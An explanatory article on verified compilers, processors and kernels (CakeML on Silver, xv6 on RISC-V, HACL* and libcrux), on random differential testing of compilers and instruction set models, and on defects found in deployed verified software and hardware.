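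One of their examples is a program that counts words. The final theorem makes three assumptions:

- The input is no larger than a fixed limit of about 5 MB.
- Memory initially contains the compiled program, the code for system calls, and the input.
- The memory and the other components around the processor behave as modelled.

Under these assumptions, the Verilog circuit eventually halts and stays halted. By then it has written a prefix of an output that satisfies the word-count specification, and the whole output if the program reports success. The output can be partial because CakeML's theorem allows a program to stop early when memory runs out.

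The proof connects the specification to a CakeML program, the program to Silver machine code, the machine code to the instruction set model, and the model to the circuit. The circuit exists in two forms, the first of which is a HOL4 function that the developers refined by hand from the model. In the model, for example, every instruction computes the address of the next one. A literal translation would have given each instruction its own circuitry for this, so the developers used one shared component instead.

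A code generator then translates the HOL4 function into Verilog and, on each run, proves that the two behave alike. Lööw and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that counts pulses and switches on a signal called "done" once the count exceeds 10. They prove that "done" eventually comes on if pulses keep arriving. They do this for the HOL4 function, where the proof is easy, and the generated theorem carries the result over to the Verilog code.

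The processor theorem was slightly too weak for joining the proofs. It guarantees a matching clock cycle for each instruction but puts no condition on the cycles between. In principle, the circuit could therefore change a finished program's output while waiting for memory. The developers needed a separate lemma showing that nothing visible changes in any clock cycle after the program ends.

CakeML programs also need system calls to read input and write output, and CakeML's theorem normally assumes that these calls work. No operating system runs on Silver, so the developers wrote the calls in machine code and proved them correct by hand. Lööw and colleagues say this setup took much more work than they expected.

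### What joining the proofs uncovered

CakeML's theorem assumes that the program is loaded correctly, which includes a condition on how certain pointers are aligned. When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that Silver satisfies this assumption, they found that parts of it contradicted each other. The contradiction was unrelated to Silver and was already in the compiler's published main theorem.

A contradictory assumption is a serious error because no machine can satisfy it. The theorem is then true but applies to no machine, and a proof assistant still accepts it. The error was easy to fix, and nothing suggests that it made the compiler produce wrong code. But experts had relied on the theorem for some time, and nobody noticed the contradiction until somebody had to prove the assumption for a particular machine.

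The join also exposed a misuse of the out-of-memory allowance. CakeML programs used to check their memory layout when they started and stop with an out-of-memory error if it was wrong. The theorem permitted that error, so it still held when the first programs on Silver stopped immediately because the developers had set up memory slightly wrongly. The start-up code now falls back on a valid default layout.

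### The speed of Silver and what it still trusts

Silver can run the CakeML compiler itself, with a theorem that the compiler's output on this hardware is correct. Compiling a one-line program that prints a greeting takes about four hours on Silver and two to three seconds on a modern Intel processor, so Silver is roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times slower. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines takes Silver a few seconds.

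The trusted computing base no longer contains an instruction set model or an operating system's loader. It does contain these items below the Verilog code:

| Trusted item | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model of Verilog | The real tools interpret the language differently |
| Printing of the Verilog code | The text differs from the verified circuit |
| Vivado, the program that turns Verilog into an FPGA configuration | It has a bug and produces a different circuit |
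| Extra Verilog code around the processor | It connects the processor to memory incorrectly |
| FPGA and memory chips | They are defective or fail |
| A Python script on a separate ARM processor | It loads memory or handles text output incorrectly |

The developers limited the first risk by using a small part of Verilog whose meaning is uncontroversial. In the last item, the verified processor depends on an unverified one running Linux. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and think simpler ways of loading memory and displaying text could replace it.

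### A light bulb controlled over a network

Silver has its own instruction set, and its programs receive all their input before they start. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier projects for simplifications like these. Their own system is a light bulb controlled over a network. It uses RISC-V, a real instruction set, and interacts with its surroundings while it runs.

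The application and its device drivers are written in bedrock2, a simple C-like language, and a verified compiler translates them to RISC-V machine code. The processor has a four-stage pipeline and is written with Kami, a Rocq library for specifying and verifying hardware. A single proof, checked in Rocq, covers the application, drivers, compiler and processor together.

The final theorem concerns traces. A trace is the list of everything the system receives and sends, in order. Let *Good* be the set of acceptable traces. A simplified definition of *Good* would allow the light to change only after a valid network packet has requested the change. If *m* is the machine code, the argument has this form:

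> traces(model running *m*) ⊆ *Good*
> traces(processor running *m*) ⊆ traces(model running *m*)
> therefore traces(processor running *m*) ⊆ *Good*

The first line comes from the proofs about the software and its compiler, and the second from the proof about the processor. The instruction set model appears in both lines but not in the conclusion, so to understand what the theorem means, a reader has to understand *Good* and the description of the processor but doesn't need to read the model. The semantics of bedrock2 is also absent from the conclusion, because it appears only in the steps that lead to the first line.

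An error in the model does not invalidate the conclusion either. Suppose the model defines the subtraction instruction as *q* − *p*, while the RISC-V manual defines it as *p* − *q*. Because the compiler and processor are both proved correct against the model, the compiler must generate code for the reversed instruction and the circuit must reverse the subtraction too. The light would still work, although the processor would not conform to the RISC-V manual.

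The project had two definitions of RISC-V, one written for software proofs and the other for Kami. If only one of them had reversed the subtraction, the developers would have found the mistake when they failed to prove that the two agree. If the software and processor had been verified separately, each proof would have succeeded against its own definition, and the light might have failed.

This advantage disappears when someone uses only the verified hardware or only the verified software. In a 2020 talk at the programming conference PLDI, the developers described showing that their verified hardware worked with mainstream software, and their verified software with mainstream hardware. This is useful evidence that the RISC-V definitions are accurate. But a user who runs the verified software on a purchased chip has to trust those definitions again, since no proof connects them to that chip.

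The theorem doesn't cover the tools that produce the physical circuit, although MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* summarizes its scope as "everything digital". Other software translates the Kami design to Bluespec, a hardware language, then to Verilog, and finally to an FPGA configuration. Silver's proof goes further down, to Verilog. Lööw and colleagues point out that earlier hardware proofs in proof assistants, including Kami's, had no formal semantics for a mainstream hardware language. The light bulb system has a more realistic processor and input than Silver. Both systems depend on a working chip, and the light bulb system also depends on its network hardware and the lamp.

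MIT CSAIL's later framework, Kôika, addresses two of these gaps. Its translation to Verilog has a correctness proof, and Kôika models each clock cycle accurately enough to support proofs that a design has no timing leaks.

### A cryptographic server whose proof stops at the instruction set

In 2024, several of the same researchers verified a small server that changes one bit of stored state when it receives a properly authenticated message. The server runs without an operating system. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, describes a proof that covers all the software installed on the machine.

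The final theorem relates the machine code to the network packets that go in and out. It uses the mathematics of elliptic curves, the basis of the server's public-key cryptography, to define which packets count as authenticated. The theorem also includes fixed limits on memory use, so it has no equivalent of CakeML's allowance for running out of memory.

The proof of the 2024 theorem stops at the instruction set, so the definition of machine language and the chip both stay in the trusted computing base. In this respect the theorem covers less than the light bulb theorem.

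Its contribution is to join very different kinds of software proof. The developers wrote some libraries as mathematical functions and proved them by rewriting equations. They wrote other parts in a C-like language or directly in machine code, and proved those with a logic for reasoning about memory. They also used computer algebra and symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown inputs. Rocq's kernel checks the combined proof, and no compiler or other verification tool has to be trusted. By comparison, the proof about seL4's binary relies on two proof assistants, two solvers and a custom tool.

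According to Erbsen and colleagues, a reader can audit the top-level theorem without understanding or trusting the internal interfaces. The reader still has to understand its statements about packets and elliptic curves, and the proofs below it would not reveal a mistake in them. The developers also found that their productivity varied widely between tools, so some parts of such a system are harder to verify with this method than others.

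### The xv6 kernel on the official RISC-V model

The most ambitious recent proof also stops at the instruction set, but its hardware model is far more detailed. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. They started from the RISC-V definition adopted by the standards body, RISC-V International, which is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. They then added models of shared memory, a disk, other devices and power failures.

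Their theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem also covers combinations of a few commands, and files that survive a reboot. It doesn't restrict what appears on the console after a user overwrites the shell program with garbage, though the kernel still maintains its own invariants.

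The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk, so gcc is not in the trusted computing base. It also covers several things that seL4's proofs assume, including the boot code, the assembly code, address translation, and devices that write directly to memory. These are hard to verify because they operate concurrently. The model has eight processor cores, and one core can change an address table while another is reading it.

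The proof took about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of source. The seL4 proof that ends at the C code took a little over 20 per line. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished in 102 days because AI agents wrote the proofs, while they designed the overall method and worked closely on the intermediate specifications.

They found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the Sail model, and one in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. The error in the model matters most here, because proofs that end at an instruction set rely on the model being right. RISC-V International's definition is probably as good as any, but it still contained a mistake that was found only when someone used the definition for a very detailed proof.

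The theorem has other limits. It restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that hangs would satisfy it. The developers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out data leaks between programs. Finally, it assumes that writes to memory take effect in order. The RISC-V standard lets processors reorder some writes, and the theorem does not apply to chips that do this.

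| System | Highest level of the proof | Lowest level of the proof | Is the instruction set model trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CakeML on Silver | Specification of a program, such as a word counter | Verilog circuit | No |
| Light bulb | Acceptable traces of input and output | Processor design in Kami | No |
| Cryptographic server | Network packets and elliptic curves | Machine code | Yes |
| xv6 | Console input and output | Machine code | Yes |

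### Whether the method can reach commercial processors

The verified processors in these systems are much simpler than a laptop's, which has several cores, runs instructions out of order and predicts which way a program will branch. It is reasonable to doubt that a proof about Silver tells us much about such a chip. Silver's four-hour compilation also shows that a system with an excellent theorem can be too slow for ordinary work.

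However, researchers have verified some of these features separately. The Verisoft project of the 2000s had a verified processor, VAMP, that was pipelined and could execute instructions out of order. *Kami* reports a proof about RISC-V systems with any number of pipelined cores and a coherent shared memory. The difficulty has been to cover a complex processor and the rest of the system in the same proof. An unverified tool translated VAMP to Verilog, and Verisoft had no verified machine code for its own compiler. Lööw and colleagues note that Kami's multicore processor was not yet part of a larger verified system in 2019.

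A verified processor can be slow and still be useful in a device that needs little speed, such as one that switches a lamp. The CLI project began building a verified stack in the late 1980s, and LSI Logic manufactured its processor, the FM9001, as a chip. The stack's weakness was its software. One of the project's own architects called its programming languages too simple for practical use.

Some proofs now cover processors designed for practical use rather than as verification exercises. Microsoft's CHERIoT-Ibex adds memory protection to Ibex, an open-source 32-bit core for embedded systems. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* reports that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge proved the hardware observationally equivalent to its Sail specification. Their proofs are unbounded, meaning they hold for any number of clock cycles. Earlier,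 Gao and Melham verified a modified version of Flute, a 64-bit open-source processor with a five-stage pipeline, against a similar specification (*End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, 2021). Both designs extend pointers with limits on which memory they may access.

A proof like this can't simply be combined with a software proof such as the one for xv6, even though both start from Sail. The CHERIoT-Ibex proof uses Jasper, a commercial tool whose results a proof assistant can't check. The two projects also translate Sail into different languages, so a combined argument would have to trust both translations, and the bug in the Lean translation shows that this is a real risk. Finally, the xv6 proof is about a computer with eight cores and its devices, whereas CHERIoT-Ibex is a single 32-bit core, so a combined theorem would need a new processor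 proof or a different kernel.

Manufacturers of large processors also use formal proof, typically for individual units such as the floating-point unit. None appears to have published a proof that a complete out-of-order core implements its instruction set. A verified program on a laptop or server therefore still depends on the instruction set model and on the processor's unproved design.

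## Random tests of compilers and processor models

Testing is the main evidence that compilers and chips without correctness proofs work. Proved compilers need tests too, because no theorem can establish that the processor model they rely on matches a physical chip.

### Differential testing

Random programs are easy to generate, but a tester doesn't know what a random program should print. Differential testing avoids this problem by compiling each program with several compilers and comparing what the compiled versions print. If the program has only one permitted behavior, the versions from all correct compilers must print the same output, so a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the tester can usually trust the majority.

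Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers this way for three years with a program generator called Csmith. In one case, the version of GCC in a release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, with the two numbers stored as different character types. The function returned true at every optimization level.

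Undefined behavior would make the comparison unreliable. Suppose *x* holds the largest signed integer and a program tests whether *x* + 1 > *x*. The addition overflows, so the C standard allows any result. Yang and colleagues observed that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated this kind of test as true, even though they also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. Two correct compilers could therefore disagree about such a program, and the tester would report a bug that doesn't exist.

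The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behavior. It has another 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose between several results. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code serve to avoid them:

| Hazard | Csmith's precaution |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic overflow | Does the arithmetic in functions that first check the operands |
| Access past the end of an array | Forces the index into range, for example by taking a remainder |
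| Pointer to a variable that no longer exists | Tracks what each pointer may refer to, and never follows an invalid one |
| Result that depends on evaluation order | Tracks what each expression reads and writes, and discards conflicting code |

For example, if *f* might change *p*, the value of *p* + *f*() depends on the evaluation order, so Csmith discards the call and generates something else. Each finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, so a wrong value in any of them normally changes the output.

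In 2011 the generator's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion, function pointers or dynamically allocated memory, so the results don't measure how well the compilers handled these parts of C.

### Defects in ordinary compilers

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release.

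Of the 66 GCC bugs that could be traced to a part of the compiler, 49 were in the middle end, which optimizes the program, and 17 were in the back end, which then translates it into instructions for a particular processor. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to exercise the middle end, which partly explains the difference.

The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test that decides whether an optimization is allowed. LLVM, for example, could shorten "*x* = *a* or *x* < *b*" to "*x* < *b*" for constants *a* and *b*. This is correct if *a* < *b*, since the second condition then covers the first. But LLVM compared the constants as unsigned numbers, and −3 as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293. It therefore treated 0 as less than −3 and shortened "*x* = 0 or *x* < −3" to "*x* < −3", which gives the wrong answer when *x* is 0. An attempt to prove this optimization correct would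 have failed, because the proof has to show that the two conditions give equal results whenever the check passes.

Some compiler bugs found by random programs also affect real applications. On at least eight occasions, application developers independently reported a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found.

### Where CompCert's defects were

Csmith found defects in CompCert as well, but in different places:

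| Part of CompCert | Defects found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified front end | 6 | Wrong code without warning |
| Model of PowerPC assembly | 2 | Instructions that the assembler rejected |
| Not specified | A handful | The compiler crashed |
| Verified middle end | No wrong-code errors | None |

One of the front-end bugs affected the expression −1 <= (1 && *x*). The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that returned false because it treated the comparison as unsigned. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the verified portion of the compiler to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types.

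The two PowerPC bugs came from an incomplete model of the target assembly. When a function starts, an instruction reserves stack memory by moving a pointer, and the distance has to fit into a signed 16-bit field. The lowest value that fits is −32,768, but CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432. The formal semantics of the assembly didn't limit this number, so the proof covered an instruction that doesn't exist on the processor. The assembler rejected the value, as the developers had relied on it to do.

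According to Monniaux and Boulmé, similar mistakes with number sizes later appeared in CakeML's code for 64-bit MIPS processors and in CompCert's for 64-bit ARM. They warn that an assembler might not catch every such mistake.

Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors with Csmith. This is strong evidence that the proof prevents real bugs, although the comparison with GCC and LLVM is not entirely fair, because CompCert performs fewer optimizations and so has fewer places where bugs can occur. But simplicity alone doesn't explain the result, since TCC, which does not optimize across statements, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM.

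The result has influenced industrial users. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how Framatome uses CompCert to compile control software for nuclear power plants. They cite tests on synthetic C code as independent confirmation that CompCert's bug rate is orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. They also wrote a verified replacement for CompCert's code for expanding memory copies, one of the unverified parts in which people had found bugs.

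Random tests remain useful for the parts that have no proof. The developers of CompCert-KVX run Csmith and a similar generator, YARPGen, and compare their compiler's results with gcc's. Random programs exposed the bug that printed "nand" as "and". But the 2011 version of Csmith could not have found the bug that put the arguments of multiply-add instructions in the wrong order, because CompCert emits those instructions only when a program explicitly requests a particular floating-point operation.

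### Faults in Dafny's verifier and in its compiler

Dafny has an automatic verifier and a compiler, and a bug in either can invalidate the claim that the running code is correct. The verifier might accept a false statement about the program, or the compiler might turn a correctly verified program into wrong code. *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, by Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), describes XDsmith, a tool they built to test both.

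Testing a verifier requires programs whose correct verdict is known in advance. XDsmith generates programs that take no input and contain no loops or recursion, so each has exactly one execution. It runs each program and records the values. If a function that adds 2 receives 1 and returns 3, XDsmith writes a specification that requires the input to be 1 and the output to be 3. It then uses the recorded values to add assertions that are known to be true or false. The verifier should accept the program if all its assertions are true and reject it if any is false.

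For the compiler, XDsmith uses differential testing. Dafny could translate programs into C#, Java, Go and JavaScript, so the tool compared the four results. Over three months, with about 100,000 programs a day, Irfan and colleagues found 31 bugs:

| Component | Fault | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Accepts a program that it should reject | 3 |
| Verifier | Rejects a correct program | 8 |
| Compiler | Produces a program that behaves wrongly | 11 |
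| Compiler | Produces code that the target language rejects | 8 |
| Other | Prints Dafny source code incorrectly | 1 |

Only the faults in the first and third rows threaten a proof's guarantee, since the others cause an error message or an inconvenience. None of the three bugs in the first row involved the verifier accepting a false assertion. In one, the verifier accepted an array with no specified length, and the C# compiler then rejected the translated program. The absence of accepted false assertions is reassuring, but the random programs avoided loops and changes to shared memory, which are among the hardest things to verify.

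Several of the compiler bugs were in the libraries that support the compiled program. Dafny has multisets, which are sets that can contain an element more than once. Setting an element's count to zero should remove it, but most of the libraries stored the zero and later treated the element as present. On one short test program, the four target languages gave four different answers, and only Java's was right, so a majority vote could not have identified it. The buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, found by fuzzing the verified zlib code (testing it with random inputs), was also in support code that the proof did not cover.

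A more basic weakness of differential testing is that it can't detect a bug that gives every version of a program the same wrong answer. For example, Dafny compiled the operator for "is a superset of" as "is a subset of" in all four languages, so every version printed that {1} is a superset of {1, 2}. XDsmith found the bug only because it turned the printed answer into an assertion, which the verifier correctly rejected.

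*Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that address this weakness. Both work out a program's expected output independently of Dafny's compiler. One of them can also write the same program in several equivalent ways, for instance by changing *a* + *b* to *b* + *a*, and check that the result stays the same. Unlike XDsmith, both tools generate loops.

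Donaldson and colleagues found 24 further bugs, nine of which could make a compiled program fail or give a wrong result at run time. In one case, a program created a set containing a single two-element array and asserted that the set's size was 1, which is correct by Dafny's rules. The compiled Java program printed the size as 2. They turned the verifier off during these tests, so the results can't be used to compare its reliability with the compiler's.

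A compiler that keeps changing also needs repeated testing. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson, 2025) describes a system that runs a short random test on each proposed change to Dafny. The system found three new bugs. It also raised many false alarms about an unfinished translator, reporting failures caused by features the developers already knew were missing. Random testing is thus most useful once a compiler is fairly complete, although bugs are easier to fix soon after someone introduces them.

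### Comparing an instruction set model with a chip

Differential testing can also check an instruction set model against a real processor. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen described this in 2010 for their HOL4 model of ARMv7, the processor family used in seL4's binary proof. They derived the model's result for an instruction by proof in HOL4, ran the instruction on an ARM development board, and compared the two results.

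Almost any random pair of values will expose a processor model that subtracts its operands in the wrong order. Random tests are much less likely to catch a mistake that affects only one unusual shift distance or one status flag, so testers also have to choose special values.

Instruction sets have a counterpart to undefined behavior. ARM's manuals call the results of some instructions "unpredictable", which means two correct chips may give different results. A tester has to leave these cases out, because the result on one chip doesn't show what another will do.

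This kind of test would not have found CompCert's PowerPC error. A tester who starts from valid machine instructions can never produce one containing −44,432, because that number doesn't fit in the instruction. The model wrongly allowed numbers that don't fit, and it took a test of the whole compiler to reveal the error.

Researchers have run larger tests on the models written in Sail, the language of the official RISC-V definition. In 2019 Alasdair Armstrong and others presented Sail models of ARM, RISC-V and MIPS processors that were complete enough to boot operating systems such as Linux. They had translated the ARM model automatically from ARM's internal definition, and ran one version of it on the test suite that ARM uses to validate processors. Booting an operating system tests far more of a model than running single instructions does, including address translation and interrupts, but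 it can miss errors in cases that the operating system never uses.

Sail can produce both a fast emulator and definitions for proof assistants. Tests usually run on the emulator, while proofs use the definitions, so a bug in the translation could make a proof depend on something that nobody tested. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found such a bug in the translation to Lean. Fox and Myreen's method is slower but avoids this problem, because the tested result is a theorem about the model used in proofs.

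Testing is harder still when several cores share memory, because the same program can give different results on different runs. Researchers test such processors with short programs called litmus tests. In one, two variables *x* and *y* start at 0. The first core sets *x* to 1 and then reads *y*, while the second sets *y* to 1 and then reads *x*. If every operation took effect immediately and in order, at least one core would read 1. On many real processors both can read 0, because a write may wait in a buffer while the core goes on to the next instruction. A single run in which both cores read 0 refutes a model that forbids this result. If the result never appears, the chip may still allow it under conditions that the test did not create.

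### What a run without failures is worth

Suppose a compiler fails on a randomly generated program with probability *p*. The chance that it handles *N* independently generated programs without an error is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is below 5% when *p* is more than about 3/*N*. If the compiler passes a million such tests, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about three in a million programs generated this way.

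The bound applies only to programs that the generator can produce. The more thorough of the two tools from Donaldson and colleagues covered only about 46% of the lines in the part of Dafny they measured, while Dafny's ordinary test suite covered 74%. But coverage is an imperfect guide to how well a tool finds bugs. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to the test suites of GCC and LLVM raised the share of executed lines by less than half a percentage point, even though Csmith had found hundreds of bugs that those suites missed.

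Random tests are almost useless against a carefully hidden backdoor. Suppose a compiler inserts malicious code only when a program contains one particular 64-bit number, which the attacker picked at random. The attacker can trigger the backdoor at will by including that number in a program. A billion test programs with a thousand random 64-bit numbers each would contain 10¹² numbers. The chance that any of them would trigger the backdoor is about 10¹² / 2⁶⁴, or one in 18 million, so the compiler would almost certainly pass every test.

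## Defects found in deployed verified software and in hardware

Random tests search for defects with artificial inputs. Audits, bug reports and data-center records also document defects that people have found in finished systems. In verified software, most of these defects are in parts the proof doesn't cover, and some are in the specification or in proofs that nobody had run.

### seL4's record since 2009

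The seL4 team reports no defects in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the functional-correctness proof in 2009. Nobody has found a defect against the integrity proofs either. Unverified parts of the verified configurations had small defects, which concerned hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. The developers also found defects in configurations without a proof, such as the multicore kernel, although they report fewer per line than in normal software.

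These are the project's own figures. Its developers decide whether a fault belongs to the verified code, and they have an interest in the answer. But the code and proofs are public, so an outsider who found a counterexample could publish it.

If the proof is sound, this result is expected, because a functional-correctness defect means that the C code departs from its specification. The record is therefore mainly evidence that Isabelle and the C semantics are reliable. It can't show that the specification describes what users want. The team runs tests partly to confirm that the kernel's interface does what the developers intended.

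### An audit of three distributed systems

Outsiders have audited other verified systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. IronFleet's developers verified it in Dafny, while Verdi and Chapar consist largely of Rocq code extracted to OCaml. The auditors read the code, and tested it with a tool that duplicates network packets, reorders them and interrupts disk writes. They found 16 bugs:

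| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interface code connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the clients. It is usually a few hundred lines long, and nine of the 11 bugs found in it made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When the call returned only part of it, the server crashed. Verdi also separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check the data for these characters, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Finally, Verdi emptied its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost both.

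These are failures in the chain's link to the runtime and operating system. The real system could do something that the proof's model of it did not allow.

One of the 11 bugs occurred in a function extracted from verified Rocq code. The function calls itself once for each log entry that a server has missed. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the calls used up the stack and the program crashed. The theorem about the function was still true, because functions in Rocq have no stack.

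Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools were more dangerous for the proof because they could make the tool report success for an incorrect program. Incompatible libraries triggered one, and an operating-system signal at the wrong moment triggered the other. Both were in the code around the verifier, and the audit did not cover the verifier's core.

Neither of the two specification bugs had made a server behave incorrectly. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. In Chapar, a check in an example client repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it, so the check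 could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically searched for protocol bugs, which are common in unverified systems of this kind. They found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no interface bugs. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, whereas Verdi's developers had wrongly assumed this. The study covers only three prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues note that their focus on source code and specifications may under-represent bugs elsewhere in the trusted computing base.

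Interface bugs are also comparatively easy to find. The testing toolkit that came out of the audit detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Verified cryptographic libraries

Verified cryptographic libraries have reached far more users than these prototypes. HACL\*, for instance, supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote about 245,000 lines in the verification language F\*, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C, which are unverified, support that code.

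Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who worked on HACL\*, summarizes nine years of defects in the library in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). The team twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the supporting C, for instance in code that handles byte order on platforms the team had not tested. This is again a developer's own account, and it agrees well with the audit.

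Bhargavan is now chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a newer Rust library. Cryspen verifies parts of it by translating them to F\* with hax. In 2026 libcrux became the subject of a bitter dispute. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of the security company Symbolic Software describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. He places nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

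#### Defects in the unverified code

A bug in libcrux came to light in late 2025. Some ARM processors have an instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3, and libcrux's substitute code for processors without it computed wrong hashes. According to GitLab's advisory database, these led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan writes that he introduced the bug himself, and that the modern machines on which he tested the library never ran the substitute. Kobeissi attributes decryption failures in the messenger Signal to what appears to be the same bug.

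Another defect caused the hpke-rs library to reuse nonces. A nonce is a number used to encrypt a message, and it must never be used twice with the same key. The library derived each nonce from a 32-bit counter. In Rust's release builds, the counter returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages, and the library began repeating old nonces. With some ciphers, this lets an attacker forge messages or recover their content. An attempt to prove that the counter never overflows would have failed, but this code had no proof.

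Symbolic Software (2026) also found two places where libcrux's signature-checking code for ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, violated the official standard. Cryspen fixed both in March. An earlier Cryspen advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists fixes to several wrappers and credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the problems. In one, a decryption error stopped the whole process instead of returning an error message.

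#### A wrong specification and proofs that nobody ran

The defects inside the verification boundary are more surprising. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) identifies three in ML-KEM, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key.

ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3328 to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *y*, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. With integer arithmetic, a programmer rounds a division by *N* by adding *N*/2 before dividing. Cryspen's specification added the wrong number:

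> standard: (3329*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down
> specification: (3329*y* + 1664) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

For *d* = 4 and *y* = 1, the standard gives 3337/16, or 208 after rounding down. The specification gives 4993/16, or 312. The number 1664 is half of 3329, which is correct for the opposite operation, where the program divides by 3329. Someone had evidently copied it. (Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for each *d* that ML-KEM uses. This is slightly overstated, since both give 0 for *d* = 11 and *y* = 0.)

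The Rust code used the correct formula, so this mistake gave no user a wrong key. A genuine attempt to prove the code equal to the specification would have failed and exposed the error, because the two compute different numbers. Symbolic Software instead writes that complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The error survived because Cryspen's build accepted the relevant module without checking its proof. A second specification error, a missing conversion step in encryption, survived for the same reason.

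The third defect was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. By default, the build skipped the proofs of modules that take a long time to check, including the one containing this lemma. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

The fourth, in ML-DSA, was in the description of a processor's vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once. Programs can call these instructions through special functions. F\* cannot analyze the code inside these functions, so the developers describe them with axioms. One description used a wrong definition of multiplication. Symbolic Software reports that this made the axioms false, so proofs that depend on them guarantee nothing.

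#### Cryspen's reply

In a post on 12 February, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that the team accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM findings in response. It reported that no automated run in the repository had ever enabled the slow modules.

The two accounts conflict on whether Cryspen checked all its proofs, and the build settings that Symbolic Software quotes support Symbolic Software's account. The examples don't contradict Bhargavan's narrower claim that the verified Rust code did not compute wrong results, since they show correct code with wrong specifications or a false lemma. But no proof ruled out errors in those modules, although users had reason to think one did.

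Symbolic Software sells security services and writes angrily as a party to the dispute, but readers can check its arithmetic. Bhargavan stresses that libcrux is a young, pre-release library and that its documentation has to state what the team has proved. According to the blog flyingpenguin, he later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. His later paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), extends the criticism to hax, arguing that verification with the tool covers less than it appears to.

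### Processors that silently compute wrong results

A program with a complete proof can still produce a wrong result on a defective chip. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the program finishes normally with no sign of an error. The processor's own error reports miss such faults, and Dixit (2021) warns in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* that tracing one can take months of engineering work.

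Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) describes a hardware fault that took more than a year to find. The company's storage software sometimes failed to decrypt its own data, although the code and the keys were correct. The engineers traced the failures to one multiplication instruction that sometimes gave a wrong result on a particular cloud machine. A proof of the encryption code would not have prevented this, but the encryption's built-in integrity check detected it, so the program reported an error instead of returning false data.

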